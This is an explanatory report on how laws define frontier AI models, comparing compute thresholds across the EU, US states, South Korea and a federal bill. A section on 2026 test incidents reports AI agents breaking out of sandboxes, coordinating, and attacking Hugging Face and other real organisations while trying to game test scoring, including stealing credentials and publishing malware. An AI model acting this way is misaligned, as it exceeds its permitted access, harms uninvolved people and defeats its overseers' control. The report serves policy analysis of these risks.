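# Frontier AI Models with Autonomous Decision-Making: Legal Definitions, Capability Thresholds and Mandatory Requirements

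## What would this category cover, and why do some want it regulated separately?

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability that any developer has reached. Familiar examples are the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) limits the term to models that trail the best current performance by at most a year, so a model can lose the label simply because its rivals improve. Several governments and many researchers want such models to form a separate legal category with its own duties. They are most concerned about models that can plan and act for long stretches without a person approving each step.

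### Models, systems and agents

A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, plus the code that uses them to turn an input into an output. In training, the developer's computers set the weights by adjusting them repeatedly until the outputs score well. On its own, a model only produces outputs. A system is what someone builds around the model, with a chat window, standing instructions (the system prompt) and filters that block some requests.

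Scientific American describes AI agents as models connected to tools and designed to act across many steps on their own. The tools might be a web browser, a command line or a company's payment account. The surrounding software feeds the result of each action back to the model, which then picks the next action. The same model can be used in a chat assistant in one product and an agent in another. This makes it hard to regulate "autonomous models", because much of the autonomy comes from the connections and permissions that people add later.

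Autonomous decision-making here means choosing and carrying out actions without a human approving each one. The term implies nothing about consciousness or free will, and autonomy comes in degrees. A coding agent that must ask before it deletes a file has less autonomy than one allowed to delete files without asking.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: roughly, one addition or multiplication of two numbers with decimal places. (FLOPS, with a capital S, usually means operations per second, which is a speed.) A common rule of thumb for language models is

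training compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens,

where a token is a fragment of text about the size of a short word. A model with 500 billion weights that trains on 15 trillion tokens would therefore need about 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Legislators have mostly drawn their lines at 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP, so this imaginary model would fall inside some laws and outside others.

### Thresholds, red lines and duties

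Legislators who regulate frontier models separately have to write a test for which models the law covers and a list of duties for the developers of those models.

The test is usually a threshold. A compute threshold is set at a given amount of training compute. A capability threshold is set at something a model can do in tests, such as breaking into a well-defended network without human help. A risk threshold is set at a given probability and severity of harm, such as a one-in-10,000 chance per year of an attack that kills a thousand people (an invented example). People care about the risk itself, but nobody can measure such a probability directly from a model. Capability is a sign of risk and is easier to observe, though testing for it is expensive and can miss things. Compute is easier still, since a developer can estimate it before training starts, but it is two steps removed from the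 harm people want to prevent.

A red line is a capability, behaviour or use that the law prohibits regardless of safeguards, whereas a model that crosses a threshold may usually go ahead under extra duties. Signers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* urged governments to agree on "clear and verifiable red lines" by the end of 2026. Jackson (2025), in *Over 200 Leaders Demand Binding Global AI Rules Before It's Too Late*, gives the examples of using AI to launch nuclear weapons and using it for mass surveillance. Both are uses of AI, so a government could ban them without deciding which models count as frontier.

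The stricter the duties a category imposes, the more accurate its coverage test needs to be. Suppose a crude test covers ten models that pose no unusual danger. If the only duty is to publish a safety plan, the mistake wastes some staff time. If developers must wait six months for a government's permission, it keeps ten useful products off the market for half a year and gives developers a strong reason to design their next model to fall just below the threshold. Misses also matter more when the duties are strict, because a dangerous model that the test fails to cover avoids the one rule that might have stopped it. A compute threshold may therefore be accurate enough for a reporting duty but hard to defend for a licensing requirement.

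Raising the duties in steps would reduce the harm from an imperfect test. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of outside audit. They would apply the lowest, which matches the best current practice, to frontier AI generally. The next level, which gives auditors more access to confidential information and relies less on what the company tells them, would apply only to the companies closest to the state of the art. A developer wrongly included in the frontier category would then face a modest burden.

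### The 2026 test incidents

An incident in July 2026 made the argument for paying special attention to autonomy much more concrete. OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software, and it had switched off some of the safeguards in its public products to measure the models' full capabilities. It ran the agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers meant to cut them off from the internet and from one another. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got around the isolation, exchanged messages, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release drove most of the activity.

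METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that roughly 1,200 agents took part in the exchange of messages and about 700 of them went on to join the attack on Hugging Face. The figures are approximate because investigators from METR, an independent evaluation organisation, had six days on OpenAI's premises and relied heavily on AI tools, which they call often unreliable, to read the transcripts. METR and OpenAI differ somewhat on the motive. OpenAI emphasises agents that were looking for answers to their test questions, while METR thinks the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. On either account, the agents were trying to pass a test, often one with no legitimate solution, and nobody had asked them to attack Hugging Face.

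The attack caused limited damage. In its technical report, OpenAI lists production credentials, a limited amount of internal data and four private code repositories among the things the agents obtained, and reports no effect on its own customers' data. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets on the site. In a later statement, quoted by the security writer Bruce Schneier in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the company said the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that seem to relate to the test.

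OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic, the developer of Claude, to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. The set-up differed from OpenAI's. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. In one case the model took credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of real company data. In another it published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, then used credentials from one of them to get into a security company. In the third it broke into a company's application and stopped once it concluded the target was real. Neither of the two victims Anthropic had contacted by the time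 of the report had noticed anything.

Anthropic at first described these incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of alignment, meaning how far the models' behaviour matches what their developers intend. It has since changed its view. In September, Anthropic (2026) added a fourth incident, dating from January, and reported that the models had read the evidence in a biased way and acted recklessly. Its researchers replayed the malicious-software case from various points, making it clearer each time that the environment was real, and the model kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. The case in which a model had stopped also became less reassuring, because when the researchers re-ran it, the model carried on with the attack more often than not.

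In another case, the UK government's AI Security Institute ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times. AISI (2026) found that in 10 of the runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. The institute's technical paper, excerpted on the software developer Simon Willison's site (Willison (2026)), describes these attempts as unsuccessful, with no known harm. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* reports that Meta has disclosed an incident of its own. CNA's *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards* reports that OpenAI has confirmed a case that predates the Hugging Face attack, in which agents built on its models targeted another website.

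### Why autonomy gets special attention

Most earlier worry about frontier models concerned misuse, such as a criminal or hostile state asking a model for help with a weapon or a cyberattack. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Artificial intelligence is facing a crisis of control* separates that danger from models that deceive people or go rogue. The distinction matters for law because rules against misuse work by deterring or punishing a person who meant to do harm, or by making the model refuse that person's request. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI describes dangerous actions "that no human directed", and the people involved had asked for a test result. If the law is to place a duty on anyone before such an event, the obvious candidate is the developer that built and ran the model.

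Speed is another part of the argument for separate regulation. The commentator Dubach puts the campaign against Hugging Face at about 17,600 recovered actions over roughly four and a half days, or one every 22 seconds on average. Most of them failed, according to Hugging Face's account as reported by Fortune (2026), but together they opened a path. A human reviewer could not realistically have approved each action, and many would have looked harmless in isolation. OpenAI linked its own agents to the intrusion on 20 July, nine days after it began.

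Another argument for separate regulation is timing, because product law tends to apply when a company puts something on the market. The model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was an OpenAI research model that was never going to be released, so a law that attaches duties only at release would not have covered it. Anthropic's incidents happened in the kind of test that it runs before a release. Brundage and colleagues had argued six months earlier that harm can arise even if a company never offers a model to outsiders, and that auditors should therefore look at internal deployment, a developer's use of a model inside the company.

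In the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), the lead sponsors of three US state laws called the behaviour a "warning shot" and argued that much of society's digital infrastructure is at risk if researchers cannot reliably prevent it. OpenAI used the same phrase. But the incidents are a poor guide to how often this would happen in ordinary use, because each company had set its models a hacking task and removed protections that its customers' versions have. Anthropic thinks the same behaviour is unlikely when nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack.

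### Is a model the right thing to regulate?

Critics of a separate category can accept all of this and still think the category targets the wrong thing. Dubach argues that the Hugging Face incident involved an agent system and not only a model, since tools, permissions, network paths, monitoring and time shaped what the models could do. Some security specialists think the intruder's speed and autonomy were new, but not its methods. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* (2026) offers the old remedies of isolating whatever executes code and giving every account the least access it needs. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* treats the Anthropic cases as one fault in the supply chain for tests, because the same outside partner had built all four environments. Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented them.

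OpenAI has published evidence for this side. After the incident, it built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure and found that this tendency can drop more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT product. If the same weights can behave so differently in different settings, a law based only on the weights would miss much of what determines a model's risk.

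The model itself also matters. Anthropic ran roughly the reverse experiment, testing several models in a simulated copy of the malicious-software scenario. Claude Mythos 5, the model from the real incident, took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is cautious about how far a simulation carries over to the real world, and its figures aren't directly comparable with OpenAI's, but they do show differences caused by the model rather than its surroundings.

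Starting with models is also more practical, because regulators could plausibly list every frontier model in the world but not every agent. One company's tests can launch tens of thousands of agents in a few days. Since a legal category sets both who is covered and what they must do, a law could compromise by basing coverage on the model while imposing duties that concern isolation, monitoring and permissions. Brundage and colleagues lean towards this compromise. They hold that risk emerges from the interaction of digital systems, hardware and governance practices, and they would have auditors examine the whole company.

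This answers the critics fairly well when the developer also runs the agent, as OpenAI did, but less well when someone else runs it. A company that publishes its model's weights cannot control the tools and permissions that users add, and OpenAI expects open models to reach comparable capabilities soon. Restrictions can also hinder defenders. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, the models' safety filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company had to switch to a Chinese open-weight model on its own machines.

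### Where matters stand in December 2026

The European Union and several US states already have laws on frontier models. Most of these laws use training compute to determine which models they cover, and no known law uses autonomy as its main test.

Internationally, there are appeals and pledges but no agreed threshold. In September, 22 leaders signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which suggests an institution to convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed". *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (Hindustan Times, 2026) notes that the text specifies no thresholds and that the United States, China, Britain and France are not among the signatories. In November, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral signed French president Emmanuel Macron's Paris Call for AI Safety and Security,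 promising shutdown mechanisms, among other things. The document contains no deadlines or common limits on risk, and *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA considers it weak. The campaigners for red lines gave governments until the end of this year to agree on them, and with less than four weeks left, governments have not done so.

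## How do existing laws define a frontier model?

The European Union, South Korea, California, New York and Illinois have defined frontier models in law, though under different names. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027, and the other three already apply. Four of the five set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP, a number that comes from a US executive order no longer in force.

### The 2023 executive order

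Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, contained two definitions of a "dual-use foundation model". *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, compares them with later attempts at a definition.

One definition in the order described models with broad training data, at least tens of billions of weights and uses across many contexts that performed very well at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. Its examples were helping non-experts obtain weapons of mass destruction, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model also qualified if someone could easily modify it to perform that well. Safeguards in the public product did not exempt a model from the definition.

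A developer could not apply this description with much confidence, because someone would have to test the model on dangerous tasks and then decide what counts as a high level of performance. The order therefore required the Commerce Department to write precise technical conditions for the reporting duties, and it set an interim rule until the department did so. For general-purpose models, the interim rule considered only training compute and covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA.

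Maldonado points out in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that no model on the market had used that much compute when the order came out. xAI's Grok 3 was the first to do so, in February 2025. The order had been revoked by then, but legislators had already begun to copy its threshold.

### Two versions of SB 1047

California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, went through several drafts. Two of them show how much depends on whether a drafter joins conditions with "or" or with "and". In the version that the California Senate passed in May 2024, a covered model needed

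training compute > 10^26 FLOP, *or* performance similar to that of a 2024 model above 10^26 FLOP.

The final version required

training compute > 10^26 FLOP, *and* a training cost > 100 million dollars.

The performance alternative made the category wider. The drafters wanted the law to keep up with better algorithms, which let developers reach a given capability with less compute each year. The May text compared models with one trained above 10^26 FLOP in 2024, but no such model was on the market that year, so a developer would have had to estimate how well one would have scored. The comparison also stayed fixed at 2024, so if the bill had become law, the category would have grown every year and eventually included models that nobody regarded as frontier.

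The cost floor would gradually have released models from the law, because computing tends to get cheaper. The State Assembly substituted it for the performance alternative after critics argued that the bill would stifle innovation. At 2024 prices the floor made no difference, because a training run above 10^26 FLOP cost more than 100 million dollars anyway. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* also notes that a state agency could have changed the compute figure from 2027, while changing the cost floor would have required a new statute.

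The final version also had a separate rule for fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further. A company that fine-tuned a covered model using at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have created a new covered model.

### The European Union

The EU AI Act defines its most strictly regulated class of models, general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, primarily by capability, and treats compute as evidence of capability. Under Article 51 of the Act (European Union, 2024), a model belongs to this class if technical assessment, including benchmarks, shows that it has "high impact capabilities". It also belongs if the European Commission decides, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific advisers, that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent.

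Article 3(64) of the EU AI Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. The standard therefore rises whenever the best models improve, without an amendment to the Act. Applying it requires knowing how capable those models are.

The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Under Article 52, the developer must notify the Commission and may argue that, exceptionally, its model poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. Maldonado describes this rebuttal as showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. Either way, the developer has to make the case, and the model remains classified as posing systemic risk if the Commission rejects it.

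According to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, the EU threshold is sufficient but not necessary for classification, whereas the executive order's placeholder was both. "Sufficient" is slightly too strong, because a developer can rebut the classification. It matters more in practice that the threshold is not necessary, because the Commission can designate a model trained with far less than 10^25 FLOP. A likely candidate would be a distilled model, which is trained on the outputs of a stronger one.

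When deciding whether to designate a model, the Commission has to consider seven criteria in Annex XIII. They include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, results on benchmarks and other capability tests, and the number of users. The annex assigns no weights and sets no minimum scores, so the Commission has room to designate a model that the compute test misses, but its decisions are hard for developers to predict.

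The EU AI Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model, in Article 3(63), excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. On a plain reading, an internal research model like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack would fall outside the definition as long as its developer kept it for research.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025 and reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A foundation model is one trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A frontier developer is a person or company that has trained a frontier model or started to. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million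 in the preceding calendar year.

Nothing in this chain of definitions depends on what the model can do. A developer above the threshold cannot contest its status, and no California official can designate a model below the threshold as a frontier model. The state's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, but it can only recommend changes. The advantage is that a developer can work out before training whether the law will apply.

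The compute count covers the original training run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modification by the developer. If a company trains a model with 8 × 10^25 FLOP and then uses another 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26, and the model exceeds the threshold during the later stage.

Counting this way could have had the odd result of treating small companies that adapt someone else's model as frontier developers. If a start-up spends a few thousand dollars fine-tuning an open-weight model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, the resulting model's combined total is well above the threshold. SB 53 appears to avoid this problem by defining a frontier developer as a person who itself "has used, or intends to use" the threshold amount of compute. The start-up has done neither, so on the natural reading it is not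 a frontier developer.

California's definition covers a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP even if it is never released, because a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training. The EU's definition excludes research models until they leave the research stage.

New York now uses the same test as California. Governor Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and amendments to it on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a client alert from the law firm Wiley. The Act originally combined the 10^26 threshold with compute costs above 100 million dollars, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains, and it also covered distilled models. The amendments removed the cost requirement and the distillation clause in favour of California's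 wording. Models will therefore not fall outside the definition as computing gets cheaper, but a company can train a smaller model on a frontier model's outputs and keep it outside the law, as long as the smaller model's own training stays below the threshold.

The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* applies only to frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. It exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state when they do academic research on AI models, as well as the Empire AI consortium, a computing partnership.

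Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that the enacted law keeps the 10^26 and $500 million thresholds. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls the definitions "materially identical" to those in California and New York, so a developer covered in one state will almost certainly be covered in the others if it does business there.

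### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act and its enforcement decree took effect on 22 January 2026. The Act itself leaves the technical line to Article 24 of the decree, which requires 10^26 FLOP or more of cumulative training compute. A model must also use cutting-edge AI technology and be likely to affect fundamental rights widely and significantly, according to Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026). ZwillGen's *A Window into South Korea’s AI Basic Act* confirms that a model has to meet all the criteria. (ZwillGen gives the figure as operations per second, which would be a speed. The decree counts a total.)

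This makes the Korean category narrower than the American one. A developer above 10^26 FLOP can still argue that its technology is no longer cutting-edge or that few people's rights are at stake. The rights condition is unusual for a frontier law because it concerns a model's effect on society more than its danger. A model that only a few engineers can use might help design a weapon without widely affecting fundamental rights.

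It will take time to see how the criteria work in practice. The science ministry has promised a grace period of at least a year for investigations and fines, except in very serious cases. In August 2026 it was still drafting the notice on how developers should carry out their safety duties, and the software industry association BSA (2026) asked it to wait until work on revising the Act was finished.

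### The federal proposal in Congress

On 23 July 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act with four colleagues (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The House referred the bill the same day to its Committee on Energy and Commerce, among others (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). The bill would bar states from imposing new duties on frontier transparency, auditing and incident reporting, so its definition could displace the states' definition as well as add to it.

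The bill keeps the 10^26 line and California's way of counting compute. It departs from the states in how it ranks developers. The text, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), uses both revenue and spending on AI development, each measured over the preceding 36 months:

| Tier | Revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum |
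| Large frontier developer | More than 50 million dollars | At least 1 billion dollars |
| Very large frontier developer | More than 5 billion dollars | At least 10 billion dollars |

Adding an expenditure test is sensible, because an AI company can raise and spend billions before it sells much. Such a company counts as small under the state laws. The federal bill would only partly fix this, since a developer has to meet both the revenue and expenditure tests to move up a tier. A laboratory that spent 5 billion dollars of investors' money but had almost no customers would stay in the lowest tier.

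An earlier discussion draft, the Great American AI Act of June 2026, was more lenient towards small companies. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the draft kept the states' 500-million-dollar threshold for large developers. Unlike the state laws, it also required a company to have revenue above 50 million dollars to count as a frontier developer at all, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes. The July bill dropped that minimum. It also lets a Commerce Department official raise, but not lower, the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation.

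### Where autonomy appears

Several of these laws mention autonomy when defining AI, but they do not require a high level of it. Article 3 of the AI Act, in the European Union's *Definitions* (2024), describes an AI system as designed to operate "with varying levels of autonomy". California and New York define an AI model as a system that "varies in its level of autonomy". A translation tool can therefore meet these definitions, as can an agent that runs for a week without supervision.

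Autonomy has more influence in Annex XIII, which lists a model's level of autonomy and the tools it can access among the capability tests and benchmarks that the Commission must consider. This is the only place in the five enacted laws where autonomy can help bring a model into the category. The Commission could not designate a model for autonomy alone, because autonomy is one consideration within one of seven criteria and counts only as evidence that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models.

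The American statutes put autonomy into the definition of catastrophic risk. Under SB 53, this is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of three kinds of behaviour:

- The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
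- The model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", and the conduct is a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

New York copied this wording, as did the sponsors of the Illinois bill, whose engrossed text appears in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The second item nearly describes the Hugging Face attack. That attack hurt nobody and caused far less than a billion dollars in damage, so it did not meet the statutory definition of a catastrophe, but it could count as evidence that a larger one is foreseeable.

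But the definition applies only to models that have already passed the compute test, and it mainly determines which dangers large frontier developers must address in their safety frameworks. A highly autonomous model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP is outside the statute, however likely it is to evade control. California's legislators seem to have been aware of this, since their findings acknowledge that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and may need further legislation.

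The cyberattack clause requires an absence of meaningful human oversight, so it doesn't cover a criminal who closely directs a model through an attack. The weapons clause doesn't cover this case either, because it leaves out cyber weapons. The FRONTIER Act would close much of this gap by adding cyber weapons to the list of weapons. It would also treat any loss of control of a frontier model as a critical safety incident, whereas the state laws do so only if the loss of control causes death or bodily injury.

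The revoked executive order arguably went furthest toward addressing autonomy. Its descriptive definition included evading human control through deception as an example of a capability that could qualify a model. However, the reporting duties depended on the placeholder compute threshold, so this example never determined which companies had to report.

### Two invented models

Two made-up models show how far the definitions diverge. A company with annual revenue of $40 billion trained Alder with 6 × 10^25 FLOP. A start-up with no wealthy parent company trained Birch with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. The start-up had revenue of $20 million last year and has spent $300 million of its investors' money on AI development over three years. Both models are general-purpose and on sale in every jurisdiction concerned, and neither is distilled or built on another company's model.

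| Definition | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, description (revoked) | Depends on dangerous capabilities | Depends on dangerous capabilities |
| Executive Order 14110, placeholder (revoked) | Outside | Covered |
| SB 1047, May 2024 (vetoed in a later version) | Covered if it performs like a 2024 model above 10^26 FLOP | Covered |
| SB 1047, final version (vetoed) | Outside | Covered if training cost over 100 million dollars |
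| EU AI Act | Presumed covered, may rebut | Presumed covered, may rebut |
| California SB 53 | Outside | Covered, but not as a large developer's model |
| New York RAISE Act, original test | Outside | Covered if compute cost over 100 million dollars |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Outside | Same as California |
| Illinois SB 315 | Outside | Same as California |
| South Korea | Outside | Covered only if it also meets the technology and rights conditions |
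| Great American AI Act, June draft | Outside | Outside, because revenue is too low |
| FRONTIER Act | Outside | Covered in the lowest tier |

Most surprisingly, Alder falls outside every American definition that relies on compute alone, even though its developer is one of the richest companies in the industry. The revenue thresholds make no difference, because they only distinguish among developers whose models have already crossed 10^26 FLOP. If the company also had a model above that line, it would be a large frontier developer and would have to publish a framework, but the framework would apply to its frontier models, which would still not include Alder. In Europe, Alder has six times the compute needed for the presumption, and the company could avoid the classification only by persuading the Commission that the model is an exception.

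The May 2024 version of SB 1047 would probably have covered Alder too. Performance can be treated, very roughly, as depending on compute multiplied by the efficiency of the training method. Alder would then match a 2024 model trained with 10^26 FLOP if its training were 10^26 ÷ (6 × 10^25) ≈ 1.7 times as efficient. A competent developer could plausibly improve efficiency that much in a couple of years.

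Whether Birch meets the cost floors depends on the price of renting chips. If a rented chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, training Birch would take 3 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 83 million chip-hours. At 2 dollars an hour, that would cost roughly 167 million dollars, and the law would cover Birch. If the price fell below 1.20 dollars an hour, the cost would drop below 100 million dollars, and the law would not cover an identical model. That is a strange result if the law is meant to control danger, since the same capability would have become cheaper to produce.

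With revenue of 20 million dollars a year, Birch's developer could pass the FRONTIER Act's revenue test for a large developer, because three such years add up to 60 million. The start-up stays in the lowest tier only because it has spent less than a billion dollars on development. A change of ownership would matter more under the three states' laws, which would count the start-up's revenue together with its buyer's. If a company with revenue of a billion dollars bought the start-up, Birch's developer would become a large frontier developer, with the heavier duties, even though the model had not changed.

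Suppose Alder's owner sells it as an agent that runs a customer's computer systems for days without approval, while Birch only answers questions in a chat window. Alder's autonomy would not bring it within the definitions in the enacted American and Korean laws in the table. In the EU, evidence of that autonomy would probably make it harder for the owner to argue that Alder poses no systemic risk.

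## Does training compute still identify the most capable models?

Most of the laws that treated Alder and Birch differently did so because of training compute. Legislators chose this measure partly because a developer can estimate it from the planned numbers of weights and tokens before training, when capability tests can't yet be run. Article 52 of the EU AI Act relies on this by giving a developer two weeks to notify the Commission once it knows that a model will cross 10^25 FLOP, even if training is still under way.

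Outsiders can also make a rough check from the hardware:

training compute ≈ chips × peak operations per second per chip × share of the peak achieved × seconds.

Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked figures that put GPT-4's training at about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips running for 90 to 100 days. An A100 performs at most about 3.1 × 10^14 operations per second in the number format common in training, and a large run might achieve a third of that. Ninety-five days is 8.2 million seconds, so the total comes to about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, or about twice the EU threshold. An inspector with access to the company's logs could make a much more accurate estimate.

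Training compute also used to track capability closely. Researchers had found that a language model's errors in predicting text fall smoothly as training compute rises, a pattern they call scaling laws. Each new GPT model up to GPT-4 used roughly a hundred times the compute of the one before. When the White House chose its threshold of 10^26 operations in 2023, the models trained with the most compute were mostly also the most capable.

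GPT-5 broke the pattern in 2025. Another hundredfold step would have taken about 10^27 FLOP, but Transformer reports that GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, according to an estimate from the research group Epoch AI. (Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage, in which a model learns to predict text.) One reason was a shortage of chips, since a 10^27 FLOP run would have used about half of OpenAI's stock for three months. The other was that researchers had found ways to get more performance from the same compute, which is a more lasting problem for the laws.

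### More and more models above the line

A fixed threshold covers more models every year, because budgets grow and chips improve. By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above 10^25 FLOP, from about a dozen developers. That year, it also projected that there would be about 10 models above 10^26 by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. If that is roughly right, the American threshold will eventually cover many models that are years behind the best.

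At the chip speed and rental price assumed for Birch, a training run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $139 million, and one of 10^25 FLOP costs about $14 million. Only a few companies would spend the larger sum on one model, but many well-funded start-ups could afford the smaller one.

David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, raised this objection in October against a draft bill from Anthropic that set the threshold at 10^25 FLOP. In a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he wrote that the draft would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley". EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports further argument on 30 November. On this account, leading models use about 10^27 FLOP, so the proposed threshold is a hundred times too low, and small firms would find the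 compliance costs harder to bear than rich laboratories.

The point about costs is reasonable, but the comparison with 10^27 looked weaker four days later, when Anthropic disclosed how little compute it had used to train its models.

### Capable models below the line

On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and that many took considerably less. He added that public estimates of Claude's training compute have typically been too high.

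Whether this matters legally depends on what the figure includes, because California's count, which the other American laws copy, includes a developer's later training, and South Korea's decree also uses a cumulative total. The Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other later training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. If Kaplan had meant pretraining alone, the later stages might have pushed the models over the threshold.

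Most of this year's Claude models are therefore not frontier models under Californian law, and they will not be in New York or Illinois when those states' laws take effect in January. They also fall below South Korea's threshold. Anthropic is probably still a large frontier developer, since "most" allows for a few models above California's threshold. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, thinks the Mythos and Fable models used more than 10^26 FLOP and that several Opus models used less. As in Alder's case, Anthropic's legally required safety framework need not cover its models below the threshold.

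The EU's presumption starts ten times lower and should catch more of these models. It is hard to say how many, because Kaplan doesn't specify how far below 10^26 the smaller runs were.

Nesov's comment also shows how hard it is to check compute from outside. Nesov had guessed that the Opus 4 models took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, assuming Anthropic trained them in an 8-bit number format, which lets a chip do more operations per second. After the disclosure, Nesov revised the guess to 16-bit arithmetic and half as many chips. An error of about a factor of four can put a model on the wrong side of a threshold. It also means that Epoch AI's counts may be too high, since they rely on outside estimates for models whose developers keep the figure secret.

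Anthropic seems to have been surprised by the trend too. In early 2025 the company said Claude 3.7 Sonnet was below 10^26 FLOP and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars, but that future models would be much bigger, according to a note quoted by Willison (2025). Nearly two years later, most of its newer models still haven't exceeded 10^26 FLOP.

McCandlish argues for a lower compute threshold, as IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* reports. When Anthropic supported California's SB 53, it called 10^26 a starting point, and since June it has recommended 10^25 for large developers' models. McCandlish cites the Hugging Face incident as a case that the higher threshold missed, and expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most rivals because the company believes it trains more efficiently. Anthropic is an interested party, but its disclosure is more credible than a company's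 usual argument about thresholds because it gave competitors information in support of a rule that would cover more of Anthropic's own products. Sacks could still reply that the expense would be negligible for a company of Anthropic's size.

### The falling cost of a given capability

Better training methods reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that the compute needed falls by a factor of about six each year. The method combines results from many benchmarks into one capability scale. According to Epoch AI, a statistical analysis of frontier models then separates the improvement due to more training compute from that due to better software.

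If efficiency improves by a factor of *g* each year, a capability that requires 10^26 FLOP today will require 10^26 ÷ *g*^*t* FLOP after *t* years. The table shows this for the sixfold estimate, a much lower estimate, and a threefold rate chosen only to illustrate the middle of the range.

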